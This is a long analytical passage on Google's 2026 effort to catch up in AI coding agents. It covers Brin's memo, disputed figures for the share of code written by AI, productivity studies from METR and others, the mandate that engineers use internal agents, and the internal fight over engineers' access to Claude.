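The best-supported explanation is that Google had other priorities in 2025. An engineer at Google DeepMind told Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, that many of the mistakes began that summer, when the company was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. "They dropped the ball a little bit," the engineer said of coding. In Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*, an employee who had worked on training models similarly said that agentic coding lost out while Google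 raced to defend search from ChatGPT. The two sources could be the same person. But two other engineers also told Nolan that Google had failed to prioritise coding, which they blamed for later delays to Gemini.

The timing is plausible. Claude Code was still new that summer, and a large model takes many months to plan and train, so a decision made then would show up in the following winter's models. The decision was also defensible. Search was a far bigger business than coding tools, ChatGPT threatened it directly, and Gemini 3 did well enough in November for OpenAI to declare an internal emergency. Google achieved what it had aimed for, but the market had moved toward agents in the meantime.

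Google invested heavily in coding through the Windsurf deal, which led to Antigravity. That money improved the tools around the model, but the engineers were complaining about Gemini itself.

Two of Cai's sources presented scarce computing power and quarrels among leaders as a single cause. Google didn't have enough chips for everything, Gemini's many project leaders disagreed about how to use them, and areas such as coding ended up with less than they needed. The cloud division also wanted the chips for its customers, which caused friction. Training for long tasks is particularly vulnerable when chips are contested, because a model learns from many attempts at a job, and each attempt can involve hundreds of actions. At the extreme, a single run at one of the largest MirrorCode tasks took 19 days and cost $2,600.

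Scarcity explains why Google had to choose between uses for its chips, but not why coding lost out. At the time, Google was also renting some of its chips to Anthropic, its main competitor in coding. That was a decision about how to use them, even if the people training Gemini experienced it as a shortage. Google declined to comment on the claims made by Reuters's sources, but Pichai told investors in July that the company would keep expanding its infrastructure to relieve constraints on chips for training and products.

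Four of Cai's sources blamed bureaucracy for Google releasing models more slowly than nimbler rivals. Release dates give this some support. Between the launch of Gemini 3 in November and the news of the memo in April, Google released one new flagship model. In that time, OpenAI released GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, and Anthropic released three versions of Opus and previewed Mythos. More frequent releases bring more feedback from programmers, which a lab can use to fix the failures they report. But a slow schedule can't account for the gap on MirrorCode, where Gemini 3.1 Pro finished about a quarter as many programs as Opus 4.6 despite being two weeks newer.

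Low morale, the main theme of the Axios article, is a weaker explanation for the gap in April. Some employees tied the mood to Google's deal with the Pentagon, which the company signed only that month. Others said they were burnt out from always being a step behind, so by their account, falling behind caused the low morale. Google denies that morale was holding its models back. It told Axios that a smaller proportion of its AI staff had left in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that over 90% of people offered an AI job there accepted.

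Weak post-training is the most natural technical reading of the scores, though none of the insiders who spoke to Reuters, Fortune, Bloomberg or Axios named it. Gemini had the broad knowledge that a model gains in pre-training. It got 74% in Epoch AI's test of factual recall, against 52% for Opus 4.7 and 46% for GPT-5.4. But it lacked persistence in long building tasks, which a model acquires largely through practice.

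Google's own progress suggests the same thing. Gemini 3.1 Pro builds on Gemini 3 Pro, and its model card refers readers to the older model for details of the training data. But in three months the score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 43.3% to 54.2%, and on APEX-Agents from 18.4% to 33.5%. Gains of that size on the same foundation probably came from more or better post-training, and suggest that Google hadn't exhausted the gains available from it. This would also be consistent with the insiders' account, since a lab that put chat first and ran short of chips would cut back practice on long coding tasks.

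Google has since accepted part of the criticism. In August 2026 a spokesperson told Nolan that the company needed to improve its coding and agentic capabilities and that its teams were focused on that work.

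## Making models the primary developers of code

In his memo, Brin also asked Google DeepMind to "turn our models into primary developers", and the published lines don't define that phrase either. He probably meant more than having models write most of the code, since Google had already reached that point by the week the memo became public. Google's *Cloud Next '26* (2026), a blog post by Sundar Pichai, puts the AI-generated share of the company's new code at 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026.

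### What a primary developer does

Someone has to decide what a program should do, write the code, check it, and answer for it when it goes wrong. To fix the online shop that charges Norwegian customers too much tax, a programmer with an autocomplete tool does all of this with somewhat less typing. A programmer with a capable agent describes the fault and reads the finished change, while the agent does everything in between. The programmer still has to explain what went wrong if the shop overcharges Norwegians again.

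Engineers at Anthropic already work roughly like this. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of how far it has automated its own work, says that people supply the goal of an engineering task but no longer need to supply the method. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a similar division of work in March 2025, when he predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. In a passage quoted in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, he added that the programmer would still need to specify the app's purpose and overall design.

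Reviewing is harder to assign to either people or models. Pichai describes Google's AI-written code as "approved by engineers", so a person there makes the final decision. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer also checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they are merged. A model can therefore do some of the checking as well as the writing, but customers and managers will still hold a person or a company responsible for the code.

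The number of lines that a person or an AI wrote is a poor guide to which of them developed the code. Suppose a programmer types the name of a function and accepts the ten lines that an autocomplete tool suggests. The tool wrote nearly all the characters, but it only assisted, because the programmer decided that the function should exist, chose where to put it and, after a glance, judged it correct. Then suppose an agent searches the shop's code, finds the two functions that both add tax and drafts a fix. The programmer accepts the diagnosis but rewrites every line to match the rest of the project. Counting lines would credit the human with all the work, even though the agent did the hard part.

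The primary developer is better defined as whoever made most of the decisions between the request and the finished change, regardless of who typed the final version. An engineer who writes two pages of exact instructions for an agent to turn into code is still the primary developer, even though 100% of the lines would count as AI-written. This definition also connects the two halves of Brin's sentence, since agentic execution is the ability a model needs to be the primary developer.

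The Next Web's *Google’s next Gemini Pro is months behind schedule*, which retells a Bloomberg story, cites former employees who said Brin's push met resistance from engineers who believed people should still write important code so that it meets Google's standards. That view is compatible with AI writing a high share of the code, because the important code may be a small part of the total. A company could reach 90% by having agents write its tests, internal tools and routine changes, while people still write the code that ranks search results.

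### The strike team and Google's private code

The strike team was Google's main means of making its models the primary developers of code. Its focus on long-horizon tasks suited that goal, because someone who asks a model to write a new program from scratch leaves nearly all the decisions to the model. The team began as a short-term group, according to The Information, and Google reorganised it and widened its scope within months. Brin and Kavukcuoglu's direct involvement probably helped the team most in getting chips and staff.

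Borgeaud was a slightly surprising choice of leader because he had run pre-training, and Gemini's uneven scores look more like a problem with post-training. His background makes more sense given that a large part of the plan seems to have been to train the models on different data. Until then, Google had built its coding models mainly for outside customers. In April, according to heise online and Android Authority, it was turning toward models for its own engineers, trained on its own code.

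Google's code is unusual enough to make this worthwhile. The Decoder reports that it differs greatly from the public code that most coding agents learn from. Suppose a Google engineer asks an agent to add a field to an internal service. If the model was trained only on public code, its training data didn't include the libraries that the service uses. It guesses a function's name from similar public ones, and the build (the step that turns source code into a working program) fails. It may well find the right name by searching the files, but the failed build and the search add steps and use up some of the limited text that the model can process at once.

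Training on private code should remove many of these detours. A model that learns to predict the next piece of text in Google's own files picks up the names of internal libraries, which of two similar libraries engineers prefer, and where the tests usually are. Raising the success rate of each step by even one percentage point would make a large difference on a long task.

Google also has records of how its engineers arrived at their finished code. *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) describes logs that the company has curated over many years. They contain individual edits, build results, the edits that repaired failed builds, and reviewers' comments with the changes that engineers made in response. A model trained on these logs can learn how errors were fixed, which is close to the skill that long tasks require. Google could also have a model practise on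 past internal jobs and grade its attempts with the company's own tests.

There is some evidence that the internal records help. Chandra and Tabachnyk list tuning on usage logs among the key improvements to Google's autocomplete, along with larger models and better selection of the model's input. They don't give the effect of the logs separately, though, and completing a line is far easier than finishing a project. The reports from April mention only training on code, so it is unclear whether the strike team used the logs.

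Google can't release a model trained on its private code because models memorise some of their training data. An outsider who asked the right questions might get back a piece of that code, and heise online says such models are kept internal because the code contains trade secrets. Filtering the answers would be difficult, since a model can reveal how a system works without copying its code. Outside customers might not miss much, because a model that habitually uses Google's internal libraries would be annoying to use anywhere else.

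McNamee and The Decoder both report that internal models could still lead to better public ones, but give little detail on how. The most direct way would be to save time for the people who build Gemini, who write a lot of code, so that the next public model arrives sooner. Google could also find out which kinds of practice make a model better at long tasks, then use the same kinds with public code. An internal model might also write practice tasks for a public one, as long as Google could make sure the tasks contained no private code.

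One drawback of the plan is that Google engineers who work with a private model will find that model's faults and may miss some of Gemini's. By contrast, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, was writing all his code with Claude Opus 4.5 in January, according to *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026). Anyone could buy that model, so whatever annoyed Cherny about it was probably annoying customers too.

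### What the percentages count

Much of the coverage of the memo compared the share of code written by AI at Google, about 50%, with the share at Anthropic, nearly 100%. Wallstreetcn calls this difference the direct trigger for the strike team. That looks like the outlet's own inference, and the two numbers aren't really comparable.

The 50% figure comes from Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's finance chief. In February an analyst asked her how the company would keep finding efficiencies to fund its growing investments. "About 50% of our codes are written by agents, coding agents", she replied, according to the transcript of Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*. She added that engineers then review the code, but didn't explain how Google calculates the figure. She didn't mention Anthropic in her answer, though some retellings also credit her with the Anthropic figure.

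Ashkenazi was probably including autocomplete and other kinds of assistance when she credited half of the code to "agents". In his post, Pichai gives the same 50% for the previous autumn, but for all AI-generated code, and says Google is only "now shifting to truly agentic workflows". That shift would have been well advanced if agents had already been writing half of the code in February.

Pichai's 75% also refers to new code and has no stated counting rule. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) reported it on 24 April, two days after Android Authority wrote that Google used AI for about half of its code. The 50% figure was therefore out of date almost as soon as people began using it to explain the memo.

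Google's engineers have explained one rule, for autocomplete. Chandra and Tabachnyk take the characters that programmers accept from AI suggestions and divide them by the sum of those characters and the ones typed by hand:

*AI share = accepted characters ÷ (accepted characters + typed characters)*

Under a measure that excludes pasted code, AI's share had reached 50% by June 2024. Yet later that year Pichai told investors that AI generated "more than a quarter of all new code", in remarks quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse #113*. The share is unlikely to have halved in a few months while the tools were spreading, so the two figures must use different measures. The later rise from 25% to 75% is meaningful only if Google used the same measure throughout, which neither Pichai nor Ashkenazi confirmed.

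The Anthropic figure originated in a post on X by Cherny, who wrote that AI had produced 100% of his code for over two months, including small edits. He said he had submitted 22 changes one day and 27 the day before, and that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the code in the rest of the company. An Anthropic spokesperson gave Nolan a lower company-wide figure of 70% to 90%, and said AI wrote about 90% of Claude Code's own code.

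Anthropic has since reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, counting the lines added to its production code that it can attribute to Claude. According to a footnote, the company's leaders had estimated 90% or more by including scripts and experimental code. The footnote also calls the 80% figure conservative, because the attribution system has gaps and other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining lines. Redwood Research had made much the same distinction in autumn 2025, when it estimated that AI wrote about half of Anthropic's merged code but closer to 90% of all useful code, including single-use scripts.

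| Date | Company and speaker | AI share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Google, Chandra and Tabachnyk | 50% | accepted characters over accepted plus typed |
| Late 2024 | Google, Pichai | over 25% | new code, no rule given |
| January 2026 | Anthropic, Cherny | "pretty much 100%" | no rule given |
| January 2026 | Anthropic, spokesperson | 70–90% | no rule given |
| February 2026 | Google, Ashkenazi | about 50% | code "written by agents", no rule given |
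| April 2026 | Google, Pichai | 75% | new code, no rule given |
| May 2026 | Anthropic, *When AI builds itself* | over 80% | merged lines attributed to Claude |

The official company-wide figures for that spring were 75% at Google and over 80% at Anthropic, a much smaller difference than 50% against nearly 100%. The true difference could still be large, because Anthropic attributes its lines to Claude, whereas Google may be counting every accepted autocompletion.

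The share of code written by AI reveals little about how a team uses it. Suppose one of two engineers writes 1,000 lines, half of them by accepting autocomplete suggestions, and the other has an agent write 4,000. AI has produced 4,500 of the team's 5,000 lines, or 90%, though only one engineer uses an agent. If the agent had done the same job in 2,000 lines, the share would be 83%, so wordier code raises the figure without any more work getting done. The share also doesn't account for difficulty, so it would be the same even if the first engineer's 500 handwritten lines were the difficult part of the project.

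### Whether more AI-written code means faster work

Early experiments on AI assistance mostly found gains. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarises several of them. In one, developers building a small web server were 55.8% more productive with AI. In three field experiments with 4,867 developers, those with an assistant completed 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained more. Google ran its own randomised trial in 2024, *How Much Does AI Impact Development Speed?*, which *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) lists among earlier work. These experiments are out of date for judging Brin's request, because agents that finish whole tasks were barely in use at the time.

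METR, a research group that measures what AI models can do, got the opposite result in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed real tasks from their own projects, and randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), though the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

This result, often the first that sceptics of AI coding mention, is out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, though the returning developers' estimate has changed a lot in a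 year.

METR thinks its new figures are probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for $50 an hour, and some of the keenest users didn't take part. The lower pay may have put people off too, since METR had paid $150 an hour in the first trial. Between 30% and 50% of participants also held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

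Leaving out a few such jobs can hide most of the benefit. For example, a developer might have nine tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand but two with an agent. AI cuts the total from 65 hours to 47, a saving of 28%. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the measured saving is zero. Agents also made it harder to record time, because people would work on something else while an agent was running and then struggle to say how long the first task had taken.

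Surveys avoid that problem but depend on people's judgement of their own work. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Their median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard when a simple chart would have been enough.

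Even the lower range may be too high. METR's staff, who know about the 2025 result, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven people who claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Respondents remembered a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown.

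The same pattern appears in the wider research. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed studies of AI coding assistants and counted 187 different markers of productivity and related outcomes, of which a typical study used five. Most reported effects were positive, but positive results were more common where researchers had asked people for their impressions, and neutral or negative results were more common where they had measured outcomes or used statistical tests.

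None of these studies tests what happens when a whole company moves to agents. The best available numbers on that come from Anthropic, whose typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain. Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to estimate the size of the overstatement (Kwa 2026), though not all of his colleagues agree with him.

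Kwa starts with a standard economic formula in which a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else, such as thinking and planning experiments. If the researcher spent half of the time on code before AI arrived, the formula is:

*output = code*^0.5 × *other work*^0.5

When code increases eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or 2.83. If AI helps less with high-stakes code than with routine code, the estimate drops to between about 2.3 and 2.7. AI can also make code more verbose; in METR's first trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use it. Dividing by 1.83, a rough middle value, reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4 and the gain in output to about 2. Kwa's own best guess is 2.5.

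That gain, if real, is much bigger than any METR has measured in a trial. The estimate also depends on the assumption that engineers spend their time where it is most useful. Kwa admits that this is doubtful, partly because writing code with AI is fun. Redwood Research was more sceptical in 2025. It guessed that even if AI really wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, since AI lets people produce lots of code with very little value.

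Some of the extra code is clearly valuable. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, so presumably nobody would have done it. Google's best example is a complex code migration, which agents and engineers finished six times faster than engineers alone could have a year earlier. But the companies chose these examples themselves, and a migration suits agents particularly well because it usually consists of many similar edits and the new program can be checked against the old one.

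The evidence on quality is weaker. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026, though not all agree. Claude's success rate on its most open-ended tasks rose 50 percentage points in six months to 76%, but a Claude model judged which attempts succeeded.

More code also means more to review. Suppose an engineer spends half the week writing code and half on other work, and an agent makes the writing four times faster. The same work now takes 62.5% of a week, so the engineer is 1.6 times as fast. If reading the agent's code takes another tenth of a week, the engineer is only about 1.4 times as fast. Anthropic reports that human review has already become a bottleneck. Cherny made the same point in June, in a talk recorded in Fortune's *Anthropic Claude Code creator* (2026). He said Anthropic responds by having several Claude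 agents review code from different perspectives, and that "we catch pretty much every bug".

Anthropic found a more modest benefit when it looked back at past incidents on its chatbot's website. An automated Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. Those bugs had slipped past the company's engineers, so catching a third is useful, but it leaves many for people to find. Google still has engineers approve the code its AI writes. Unless they can check code much faster than before, the company might not ship much more even if its agents write far more.

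## The requirement to use internal agents

The Verge quotes Brin's demand that every Gemini engineer "must be forced to use internal agents" for complex jobs with many steps, which didn't leave them to decide for themselves whether agents would save time. None of the published lines explain why, but the wording limits the possible reasons.

### Who, what, how and with which tools

"Every Gemini engineer" means many more people than the strike team, but far fewer than all of Google or even all of Google DeepMind, which also has scientists working on subjects such as protein structure. Gemini engineers build the model behind Google's coding agents, so Brin wanted the agents' users to be people who could also fix them.

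Brin required engineers to use internal agents for "complex, multistep tasks," the kind of work on which Gemini was weakest. This choice makes more sense if he wanted engineers to run into the failures than if he wanted quick savings. A company that wants to save time quickly would start with routine work, such as making the same small edit in 300 files, where agents rarely fail and a person can check the result at a glance. Brin may also have thought that agents already handled the routine work.

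Most Google staff couldn't use Claude Code or Codex, so for them the word "internal" would have been nearly redundant. But three former employees said that some Google DeepMind teams used Claude Code, including people working on the Gemini model itself, according to the Bloomberg story in The Star. Brin's demand therefore applied to one of the few groups allowed to use the rival tool, and he may have been trying to stop them using it. However, "internal agents" could also just be what people at Google call their coding tools, and engineers who have to use those for hard jobs could still use Claude Code for the rest.

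"Forced" could mean anything from a manager asking about agents every week to a rule that large changes must start with an agent. The Decoder, heise online and Wallstreetcn report the demand, but none of them gives a deadline, a penalty or the name of anyone who checks compliance. It is unknown whether a Gemini engineer could refuse without consequences.

Later reporting gives little evidence of whether the rule was enforced. The engineers who spoke to Nolan in August described 60-hour weeks and a "big focus" on coding, and one called Brin "incredibly hands-on". Her article doesn't mention compulsory agents, but it was about delays and departures, so the omission is only weak evidence that nobody enforced the rule. A founder who works alongside the engineers can also enforce a rule to a fair extent just by asking them what they use.

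### Google's wider push

Brin's demand is separate from three wider measures, none of which the reports attribute to him: the Jetski leaderboard, compulsory AI training in some teams outside Google DeepMind, and AI goals in performance reviews.

Outlets that retold The Information's article disagree about what the leaderboard ranks. The Decoder says it ranks teams. Android Authority says Google wants to know which employees use Jetski most aggressively, and Wallstreetcn, citing two sources, also describes a leaderboard of employees' use. heise online mentions a leaderboard but doesn't say what it ranks. All of them could be right if Google records each person's use and adds it up by team.

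A ranking of individuals gives each engineer a reason to raise their own number, while a ranking of teams mostly puts pressure on managers, who might respond by helping the team members who use the tool least. It's also unclear what Jetski's leaderboard counts. Ranking by days of use, requests or accepted lines of code would each produce a different order.

The evidence on performance reviews is a little better because it comes from two separate reports. One former employee told Bloomberg that Google factors AI use into reviews. Business Insider reported that some staff had specific AI goals tied to their reviews, such as using AI to write code, according to Particle.news' *Google’s AI Tool Divide Exposes Tensions as Leaders Reject Lag Claim*. So Wallstreetcn's subheading about performance reviews was probably accurate, though the text below it didn't support it.

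Goals for "some staff" are narrower than a company-wide rule, and neither report gives their weight in a review. They are also much less demanding than what Brin asked for, because an engineer could probably meet them with autocomplete, without ever handing a long job to an agent.

### The case for compulsion

The best argument for the requirement has three premises:

1. Heavy use of an agent exposes failures that tests miss.
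2. Google can turn those failures into fixes and training data.
3. Engineers won't use the agents heavily enough unless someone makes them.

The claim about exposing failures is the easiest to accept. Bloomberg's *Google’s Own AI Researchers Jockey for Access to Its Computing* (2026) gives a small example from outside coding, in which Andrew Dai, then at Google's AI lab, noticed a weakness in Gemini when he photographed the board during a board game. Rare failures take more use to find. If an agent makes a certain mistake on one in 200 long tasks, one person who gives it 100 such tasks has a 39% chance of seeing the mistake at least once, while a group that gives it 1,000 has a 99% chance.

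The need for more agent use can't be the whole reason to compel Gemini's engineers, though, because Google already had plenty. On 13 April 2026 Addy Osmani, replying to a critic on Google's behalf, wrote that over 40,000 of the company's software engineers used agentic coding every week. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, reproduces the exchange. Even if each of those engineers gave an agent only one hard task a month, an error that occurred once in 200 tasks would turn up about 200 times a month.

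There are two better reasons to single out the Gemini group. An engineer on another team, such as payments, who sees an agent fail can only report it, while an engineer who works on Gemini may be able to trace the failure to the training data or the harness. Volunteers also tend to give an agent jobs they expect it to finish. If everyone has to use agents for hard tasks, Google can see how the agents perform on jobs people would otherwise have done themselves.

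Those jobs are also useful for training. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to move a service to a new database, the agent breaks the login page, and the engineer finishes the work by hand. Google then has the request, the failed attempt and a correct solution. It can restore the code to its earlier state, have the next model try the job many times, and reward the attempts that pass the service's tests. If the engineer had expected a failure and never started the agent, Google would have the finished code but no record of how the agent fails at that job.

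Anthropic gets much of its evidence about failures from customers. Raj Gajwani, a former Google executive now at the startup OpenArt AI, told Bloomberg that a company that wins at coding this year gets "the raw data you need to win at model capability next year". Google had fewer customers for its coding agents, but its own staff could partly make up for the shortfall. But they are an unusual sample, and a model trained only on their corrections to Google's private code might improve much less on other code.

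Fixing the model also takes more time and chips than fixing the harness. A team can repair a faulty tool in the harness within days, but changing what the model has learned requires more training, and Bloomberg reported in May that Google's own AI researchers had to wait for computing power. The requirement to use internal agents would therefore probably have improved the harness before the model.

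The evidence that voluntary use was too low is mixed. Osmani was replying to the critic Steve Yegge, a former Google programmer, who had passed on a friend's description of the company as typical of the industry: 20% of engineers were heavy users of agents, 20% refused AI outright and 60% still used chat tools. Bloomberg's sources likewise described engineers struggling to adopt AI coding at all, and were more concerned about this than about the preference for Claude Code.

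Osmani's figure of 40,000 weekly users doesn't refute that picture, because he didn't say how many software engineers Google has, and someone who runs an agent once a week counts as a user. Yegge's percentages are weaker evidence still, because they came from one friend who wasn't describing a survey. Neither man gave figures for Gemini's engineers specifically. The best evidence about those engineers is that some were using Claude Code, which suggests that their problem was with Google's agents more than with agents in general.

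Engineers can also have good reasons for their reluctance. In Stack Overflow's annual survey of 49,000 people, which heise online cites, 84% of developers used AI tools or planned to, but 46% distrusted their accuracy. An engineer who avoids an agent because it got the last three jobs wrong has already found the failures that Brin wanted to find, so requiring her to use it would help only if she also recorded those failures.

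Together, the premises support a rule that every Gemini engineer should regularly give real, difficult jobs to Google's own agents. They don't support using those agents for every difficult job, because the lab learns very little from an eleventh failure of the same kind.

### Objections

Any measure of use can reward activity instead of results. This objection applies more to the leaderboard than to Brin's sentence, which sets no numerical target. Jaana Dogan, a Google engineer, argued publicly in April against treating token use as a measure of productivity, according to *Google leaders including Demis Hassabis push back*, an account of the dispute with Yegge.

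Meta tracks how many tokens its staff use, according to The Decoder, and Wallstreetcn reports that Google copied its leaderboard from Meta. A token count rises when an agent works badly, since an agent that spends an hour on failed attempts to fix a bug uses far more tokens than one that fixes it on the first attempt. In Artificial Analysis' April test, Claude Opus 4.7 used nearly 80% more tokens than Gemini for about the same result, so someone who did that work with Claude would look that much more active on such a leaderboard.

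Neither outlet reports whether the rankings changed anyone's behaviour at Meta or Google. Engineers could easily raise their counts by running agents on trivial or unneeded work. The rankings could also lead a reluctant engineer to try an agent for the first time and find it useful. A usage count is probably most informative at the bottom, where it shows who never uses the tool. Near the top, the heaviest user may be the best engineer or someone with a very inefficient agent. Tying the count to performance reviews makes inflating it more tempting, because most people care more about a review than a place on an internal list.

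The most direct objection to Brin's demand is that a weaker tool slows down the people building its successor. A former employee, arguing for Claude, said, "You want the best people to use the best tool, even inside Google." The slowdown is greatest on complex tasks, where Gemini trailed furthest.

The lost time could still be worthwhile. Suppose 500 engineers each lose 5% of their time for six months because the internal agent is worse. Google loses 12.5 engineer-years. If what they learn makes 40,000 other engineers just 1% more productive, Google gains 400 engineer-years every year. But the example leaves out the most harmful possibility, that the lost time delays the next Gemini model, which every user of the agents is waiting for. It also assumes that the improvement wouldn't have happened without the requirement. Google would get most of the benefit and lose less time if it asked engineers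 to try the internal agent first and let them switch to Claude when it fails.

Computing limits are the hardest objection to answer, because they affected engineers who wanted to comply. The former employee who described the performance reviews said that engineers who tried to use Google's internal coding tools often ran into capacity limits. An engineer could therefore lose credit for not using a tool that was unavailable.

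Requiring engineers to use agents worsens the computing shortage unless Google adds chips. A long agent session needs much more computing than a few autocomplete suggestions, and a failed session uses computing without producing any work. With fixed capacity, each reluctant engineer who has to use agents leaves less computing for colleagues who were already keen. Brin could avoid this for Gemini's engineers by finding them more chips, as he had done for other teams. But outside customers such as Anthropic and Meta also wanted Google's chips, so giving internal agents more capacity meant taking it from other uses that were also in demand.

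### The dispute over Claude in April 2026

Google barred most employees from using competing tools such as Claude Code and Codex because of security concerns, Bloomberg reported. Staff could ask for an exception if they could show a business case, according to one former employee. At Google DeepMind, those with access included people working on Gemini and some teams that built internal applications and open-source models.

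A company has an obvious reason not to send its private code to a competitor's tool, but that reason is weaker when it can run the competitor's model on its own cloud, as Google can with Claude. According to *Google leaders including Demis Hassabis push back*, Osmani wrote during the April dispute that Google staff could even use Anthropic's models on Vertex, Google's cloud platform for AI. That seems to contradict Yegge's friend, who supposedly said that some staff couldn't use Claude Code. Both may have been right, since engineers might have been allowed to call Claude through Vertex for a prototype but not to run Claude Code on Google's main codebase.

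RedUSERS' *Google libera Claude para sus ingenieros* (2026) attributes the exception at Google DeepMind to model builders' need to use rival models to compare them. That is a good reason for Gemini's developers to run Claude on a set of test jobs, but it doesn't explain why teams building internal applications should have Claude Code too. For those teams, the former employee's remark about the best tool seems closer to the truth.

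Engineers told Business Insider that Claude was better for coding than the internal tools in some cases, and that the restrictions frustrated teams without access to it, according to Particle.news's summary of the report. Google was also pressing these engineers to use more AI. They had to show progress with tools that some of them thought were worse, while colleagues at Google DeepMind could use Claude.

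Relying on Claude carried a different risk, because Anthropic could cut off a competitor's access, as Wired reported it had done to OpenAI in 2025. Google was in a stronger position than OpenAI because it was a large investor in Anthropic and supplied it with chips, but it had no vote in Anthropic's decisions. The risk of losing access is a reasonable argument for having good internal agents, but it doesn't require anyone to stop using Claude in the meantime.

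### The reported threats to resign

Drecksler (2026), in *Google DeepMind engineers are allowed to use Claude for coding*, writes that when the question of equal access came up, one proposal was to take Claude away from everybody, and that Google DeepMind objected so strongly that several engineers "reportedly threatened to leave". This is the least certain part of the story, and he doesn't name a source for it. A reader could easily credit it to Business Insider, because it comes straight after a sentence about the split in access and the use of AI in performance reviews, both of which Business Insider did report.

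The story about an internal argument over access more likely came from Yegge. Particle.news separates Business Insider's findings from his unverified claims, and it attributes only the split, the frustration and the AI goals to Business Insider. On 20 April, the day before Drecksler's item appeared, Yegge posted that Googlers from several parts of the company had contacted him independently and anonymously and had broadly corroborated his first post. Willison quotes that update. Those Googlers might also have told him about the argument.

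If the threats did reach the public through Yegge, the evidence for them comes from anonymous people whom no journalist is known to have checked, and who may not have worked at Google DeepMind or heard the argument themselves. The three former employees who told Bloomberg about Claude Code at Google DeepMind don't mention threats in its story. When employees later gave Nolan reasons for departures, they cited aggressive poaching, frustration at being behind and the chance to own shares in a company before it went public, but not access to Claude.

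The story is still believable, since good AI engineers could find another job within days and some of their colleagues did leave for Anthropic that summer. But a remark such as "I'd quit if they took Claude away" could have become a threat to resign after two or three retellings. The claim suggests that some engineers valued Claude highly, though it's poor evidence that Google was about to lose anyone over it.

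### Claude for all engineers in September 2026

In mid-September 2026, Business Insider reported that Google had let engineers across the company use Claude. They could use Claude Opus 5 through Antigravity, with a quota for each user, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌调整内部政策，允许全体工程师使用Anthropic Claude* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report. Until then, only Google DeepMind and some staff on high-priority projects had been allowed to use Claude. Amazon had similarly opened Claude and Codex to its employees earlier in the year.

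A Google spokesperson confirmed that engineers could use select third-party models alongside Gemini for specialised work (Abdullahi, *Google Lets Engineers Use Claude for Coding as Gemini Remains the Default*, 2026). Gemini remained the main model for internal development.

Google conceded that Claude was enough better at some jobs to justify giving it to people who already had Gemini. The decision also showed that the security concerns behind the earlier ban could be solved, at least when Claude ran inside Google's own platform. A month before, the company had admitted that its coding and agentic abilities needed to improve. Its newest model, Flash 3.8, still trailed Anthropic and OpenAI at coding, according to 凤凰网, and staff had grown more frustrated as the pressure to use AI increased.

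The change was still smaller than the headlines suggest. Google gave its engineers a Claude model, but inside a Google harness instead of Claude Code. The internal version of Antigravity matched the one Google sold to businesses, and Google was willing to offer Claude to those customers too. In October it added the newer Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 for eligible cloud customers, according to GadgetBond's *Google Antigravity adds Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5* (2026). So Google's engineers were partly getting what its customers could buy. The quotas may reflect the price of Claude, a shortage of chips or a wish to keep people on Gemini, but it is unclear from the spokesperson's statement which.

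Google also didn't say that it had dropped Brin's requirement. Gemini's engineers were among those who could already use Claude, so the new policy may have changed little for them. An engineer who runs Claude in Antigravity arguably meets his literal requirement, because the agent's harness is internal even though its model isn't. But his likely purpose is harder to achieve this way. If engineers save their Claude quota for the hardest jobs and give Gemini the easy ones, Google learns least about the complex, multistep tasks that he singled out.

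But this arrangement can also help Google work out why a job failed, which compulsion alone wouldn't do. When Gemini fails at a job, an engineer can give the same job to Claude in the same harness. If Claude succeeds, the problem was probably Gemini. If both fail, the problem is more likely to be the harness or the request, and more training for Gemini might not help.

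## Winning the final sprint: the argument that coding leads to self-improving AI

In the published lines of his memo, Brin doesn't explain why the sprint would be the final one. His earlier statements suggest the reason is that he expects AI to take over the work of improving AI, and he treats coding as the way to get there.

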